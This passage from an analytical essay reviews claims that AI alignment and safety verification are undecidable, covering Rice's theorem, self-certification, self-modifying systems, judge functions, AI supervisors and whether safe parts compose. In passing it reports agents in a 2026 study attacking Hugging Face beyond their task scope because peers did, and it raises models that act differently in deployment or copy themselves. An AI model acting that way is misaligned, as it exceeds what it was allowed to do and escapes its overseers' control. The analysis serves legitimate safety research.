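The theorem also doesn't imply that every checker must sometimes be wrong, because a checker may abstain. Some programs written in general-purpose languages can still be verified, as the proof of the seL4 kernel's C code shows. Brcic and Yampolskiy's conclusion therefore holds for methods that must judge every program, but not for each program separately.

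Gumbau Mezquita adds that some safe systems can't be proved safe in a given formal theory. This is true, and the programs that sound rulebooks miss are examples. So developers who discard everything they can't prove safe will discard some safe systems. That is acceptable as long as they find one useful system that has a proof, and Rice's theorem doesn't determine whether they will.

The theorem becomes more relevant if a company wants an automatic approval test for any model that training might produce, because the question then covers a whole class of programs. If the models have a fixed number of weights, fixed precision, and limits on input length and running time, the class is finite and the question is decidable. The obstacle is then computing time, as the results on neural networks showed.

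### Certifying oneself

Majumdar argues that no agent can certify its own general intelligence, and that plans for self-improving AI which rely on such certificates are therefore ill-posed. Majumdar defines general intelligence as succeeding on enough tasks from a given distribution within given resources, and meeting further conditions such as adapting to new tasks. An argument of this form would also apply to alignment, though alignment is a different property.

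Besides the gap about resource limits, the argument's conclusion doesn't follow from Majumdar's corollary. The corollary rules out an internal procedure that gives the right verdict on all agents, but an agent that certifies itself only needs to be right about itself. If the agent is generally intelligent, a procedure that always returns "yes" gives the right verdict on it. Nobody should trust such a verdict, but the example shows that undecidability doesn't prevent self-certification.

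A trustworthy verdict would need a proof, and Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what an agent can prove about itself. If a consistent formal theory includes enough arithmetic and an algorithm can list its axioms, the theory can't prove its own consistency. An agent that believes whatever it can prove in such a theory therefore can't prove in that theory that its beliefs will never contradict each other. It can still prove narrower facts about itself. For example, if its code counts messages and stops at ten a day, the agent can prove that it never sends more than ten in a day.

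### Certifying a system that rewrites itself

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as an algorithm, called the update, that turns any program into a new one. Under certain conditions on the update, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the old and new versions are either both safe or both unsafe. This is Rice's theorem applied to a property of the old program. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know the current program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be, and therefore that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

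Gumbau Mezquita's own example shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. In it, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the update keeps only the program's answer to input 0. The updated program never answers input 1, so it is never safe. If we know that the current program is safe, we therefore also know that the updated one isn't. The only undecidable question left is whether the current program is safe.

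The problem does arise with other updates. Suppose the new program answers input n exactly when the old one outputs 0 on every input up to n. Then the new program answers every input exactly when the old one always outputs 0. No algorithm can decide this, even when the old program is known to answer every input.

A lasting certificate is also possible for a system that never stops changing. Consider this update:

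```
new program, on input y:
    run the old program on 0
    if the result is 0, loop forever
    otherwise run the old program on y and output the result plus 1
```

This update meets the conditions of the theorem. In particular, it turns some safe programs, such as the one that always outputs 0, into unsafe ones. But it turns a program that always outputs 1 into one that always outputs 2, then one that always outputs 3, and so on. The program's behaviour changes with every update, and a short proof by induction shows that every version answers every input.

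Developers can therefore restrict a system to updates that have been proven to preserve safety. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting updates can put a system outside the theorem's scope, but considers this a sacrifice of generality. How much generality is lost depends on which improvements can be proven safe, and the theorem does not show which can.

The paper also criticises Melo and colleagues for relying on finite machines. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers that we can check safety on one finite computer but not on all possible finite computers, and that a self-modifying system would have to be checked on all of them. But if a system rewrites itself within a fixed memory, checking one machine is enough, because all the system's future versions are states of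 that machine. A complete check covers them all, although it may take far too long. The difficulty returns if the system can acquire more memory, for instance by copying itself to other computers.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervision by other AI systems doesn't help either, because a supervisor weaker than the system it watches can see only part of that system's behaviour, and an equally powerful supervisor needs a supervisor of its own. This argument doesn't account for supervisors that read code. A proof checker can confirm a claim about infinitely many inputs without running the program on any of them, and it can be much simpler than the system that found the proof. Likewise, the paper's theorem that every honest tester can be fooled covers only testers that judge a program by its responses to finitely many inputs.

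### Whether alignment depends on behaviour alone

Rice's theorem applies only to semantic properties, which are those that depend only on the function a program computes. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* argues that the traits we want from AI aren't semantic. For example, a driverless bus carrying twenty schoolchildren might have less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. A program that makes the best choice a minute later computes the same function as a fast one, but it isn't equally moral. Containment also depends on more than the output, because a program could write a secret into its memory, where others might read it, and erase it before giving a harmless output. The paper concludes that deciding whether a machine is moral or contained may be possible after all.

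Rice's theorem doesn't settle these questions directly, but deadlines don't make them decidable. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's theorem shows this for robots with a time limit in every cycle. Questions about memory contents are undecidable too, because we can write a program that puts the secret in its memory exactly when some other program halts.

A requirement about a program's text can be decidable. With proof-carrying code, for instance, an algorithm can decide whether a program comes with a safety proof that the checker accepts.

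A program's effects also depend on its environment. The same program might open a valve and water a garden in one place but flood a cellar in another. Rice's theorem still covers alignment once we fix the environment and the standard for judging outcomes. Two programs with the same visible behaviour then have the same effects, so alignment in that environment is a semantic property. But a proof of alignment in one environment may not hold in another.

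Majumdar argues that a guarantee of alignment has no definite meaning until someone specifies the distribution of tasks and the available resources. Suppose a guarantee requires success on 99% of tasks and an agent succeeds on 99.9%. If slightly more than 0.9% of the tasks are replaced by one that the agent always fails, the guarantee no longer holds. Majumdar writes that arbitrarily small changes can have this effect, but when an agent exceeds the required success rate, as here, a change in the mix of tasks must be large enough to eliminate that margin.

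The standard for judging outcomes is harder to specify. Großmann notes that people's values conflict and change over time, and that AI systems can change the values by which people later judge them. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer in 2000, as its users wished. If transformers later caused severe harm, the system would be misaligned in retrospect under a standard based on consequences, even though the system had not changed.

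This is a serious objection to treating alignment as one fixed property, but it is separate from undecidability. Until people settle what "aligned" means, Rice's theorem has no definite property to apply to. They can also settle part of the meaning without agreeing on the rest. For example, a hospital can require that an assistant never send patient records outside its network, and developers can try to prove separately that the assistant meets this requirement.

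### Architecture and training

CSER's reply assumes that developers design their systems, but developers of a neural network design its architecture and training procedure, while training sets the weights. *On Formally Undecidable Traits* quotes Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2019 that our task is fortunately not to work out how to control a finished, highly intelligent machine. The paper points out that many modern models are black boxes even to the people who train them, so the task may be close to the one Russell hoped to avoid.

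Choosing a suitable architecture can guarantee some properties for all possible weights. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs its confidence that an image shows a cat. If the last step replaces numbers below 0 with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1, the output always lies between 0 and 1, whatever training does, but whether the network gives high confidence to pictures of cats still depends on the weights. Similarly, a counter outside the network that stops it after 1,000 rounds guarantees halting for all weights.

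Melo and colleagues also suggest penalising a model for running too long, which can make long runs rarer but doesn't guarantee that the model halts. Their paper starts from the possibility that a model behaves well in training and then pursues a different objective in use. Such a model might also ignore the penalty.

Melo and colleagues' judge function works for all weights because the system releases only outputs that the judge approves, so the guarantee is as reliable as the judge. They assume that the judge already exists as an algorithm that always halts. This is realistic for some outputs, such as a dose of medicine with a fixed upper limit.

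When a model's output is itself a program, no judge can approve exactly the harmless outputs, because doing so would mean deciding a nontrivial semantic property, which Rice's theorem rules out. In that case, Melo and colleagues have only moved the undecidable question from the model to the judge. A practical judge could approve only programs that come with a proof of harmlessness or that will run in a sandbox, but it would refuse some harmless programs.

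They also overstate what halting achieves. Many properties of programs that always halt are undecidable, so halting makes alignment decidable only if the inputs are also limited. Even then, the check may take too long to run. They suggest 2^80 steps as an example of a tractable limit, but a million computers running a billion steps per second each would need about 38 years to complete that many.

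Developers can also check a network after training has fixed its weights, and discard it if the check fails. The verifiers in the neural network competition take this approach, which needs no guarantee for all possible weights. So far it has worked for narrow properties of networks much smaller than today's language models.

### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Melo and colleagues' construction relies on induction. If every basic part has a property, and every permitted way of combining parts preserves it, then every system built this way has the property. This reasoning is valid, so the construction depends on which combinations preserve which properties.

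| Property of each part | How the parts are combined | Does the whole always have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Always halts | One runs after another | yes |
| Always halts | A loop repeats one part until it outputs "done" | no |
| Outputs a number from 0 to 1 | The system averages the outputs | yes |
| Outputs a number from 0 to 1 | The system adds the outputs | no |
| Never contacts an outside server, whatever messages it receives | The parts exchange messages | yes |
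| Spends at most $100 a day | Ten parts spend from one account | no |

Melo and colleagues themselves discuss a loop that runs a language model repeatedly. They propose limiting the number of rounds, which turns the loop into a finite chain.

Großmann concludes that "alignment does not compose". The evidence includes a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, who built organisations of AI agents from models trained to follow a set of ethical principles. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. In another study, agents that each had a default opinion conformed to one another until the population held the opposite view. Individually harmless answers can also reveal something dangerous when combined.

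In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann reports that one agent noted the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, but continued because its peers were doing it. An agent that would stop when working alone may continue in a group, so testing it alone can miss the problem.

Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies show that training agents separately doesn't ensure good collective behaviour, but not that proofs about parts can never be combined. In the table, the ban on outside servers carries over to the group because it holds whatever messages an agent receives. The spending limit does not, but if the group may spend $100, designers can fix this by limiting each of the ten agents to $10.

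This approach requires someone to state the property of the whole and divide it among the parts. That is easy for a budget, but harder for one of Großmann's examples, in which AI agents submit so many comments, applications or legal filings that public institutions can't cope. Each submission may be legitimate, and it isn't clear what limit on each agent would prevent the overload, especially if the agents belong to thousands of unrelated users.

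### Specifications and models of the world

Even a complete proof about a system establishes only what the specification states, and only for the world as the model describes it. Andrew Dickson, arguing against guaranteed safe AI, holds that the specification and the world model are harder limits than undecidability. Großmann agrees that the programme's guarantees depend on both, and considers it a strong assumption that an open and changing environment can be modelled accurately.

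Errors in the model can matter more than the limits of the verifier. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of a serious accident within a year is at most 0.01% in the model. If the model's probabilities can be wrong by one percentage point, the true probability could be as high as 1.01%, and a better verifier could lower that bound by at most 0.01 percentage points. Small errors also accumulate over time. If the model has an independent 0.01% chance of being wrong at each step, the chance that it is wrong at least once in 1,000 steps is about 9.5%.

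Some relevant facts may not exist yet when someone writes the model. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a company improve how two proteins bind, for use in a treatment. Later, a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help could now make the pathogen more dangerous. No proof based on earlier knowledge would have covered this.

Großmann objects to relying on a low failure rate instead of a proof, because rare failures add up when many people use a system. A system that fails once per million uses and is used a billion times a day fails about a thousand times daily. Whether this is acceptable depends on the failure. A thousand badly worded emails matter little, but a single failure that lets an agent copy itself to other computers could lead to many more failures.

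A model can, however, allow for a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen, and a proof that covers the whole range holds whichever of them occurs. A car that brakes from 20 metres per second needs about 25 metres to stop on a dry road and about 100 metres on snow. If it must always be able to stop within 25 metres, engineers can limit its speed to 10 metres per second and prove that it will stop in time on either surface, although it will then be slower than necessary on dry roads.

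The range must include everything that can happen and still leave the system enough freedom to be useful. For braking, engineers can measure friction and choose a safe lower limit. For an AI system that advises millions of people, the range would have to cover how they respond, how institutions adapt and what other AI systems do. Nobody has yet shown how to set limits on all of this that meet both requirements.
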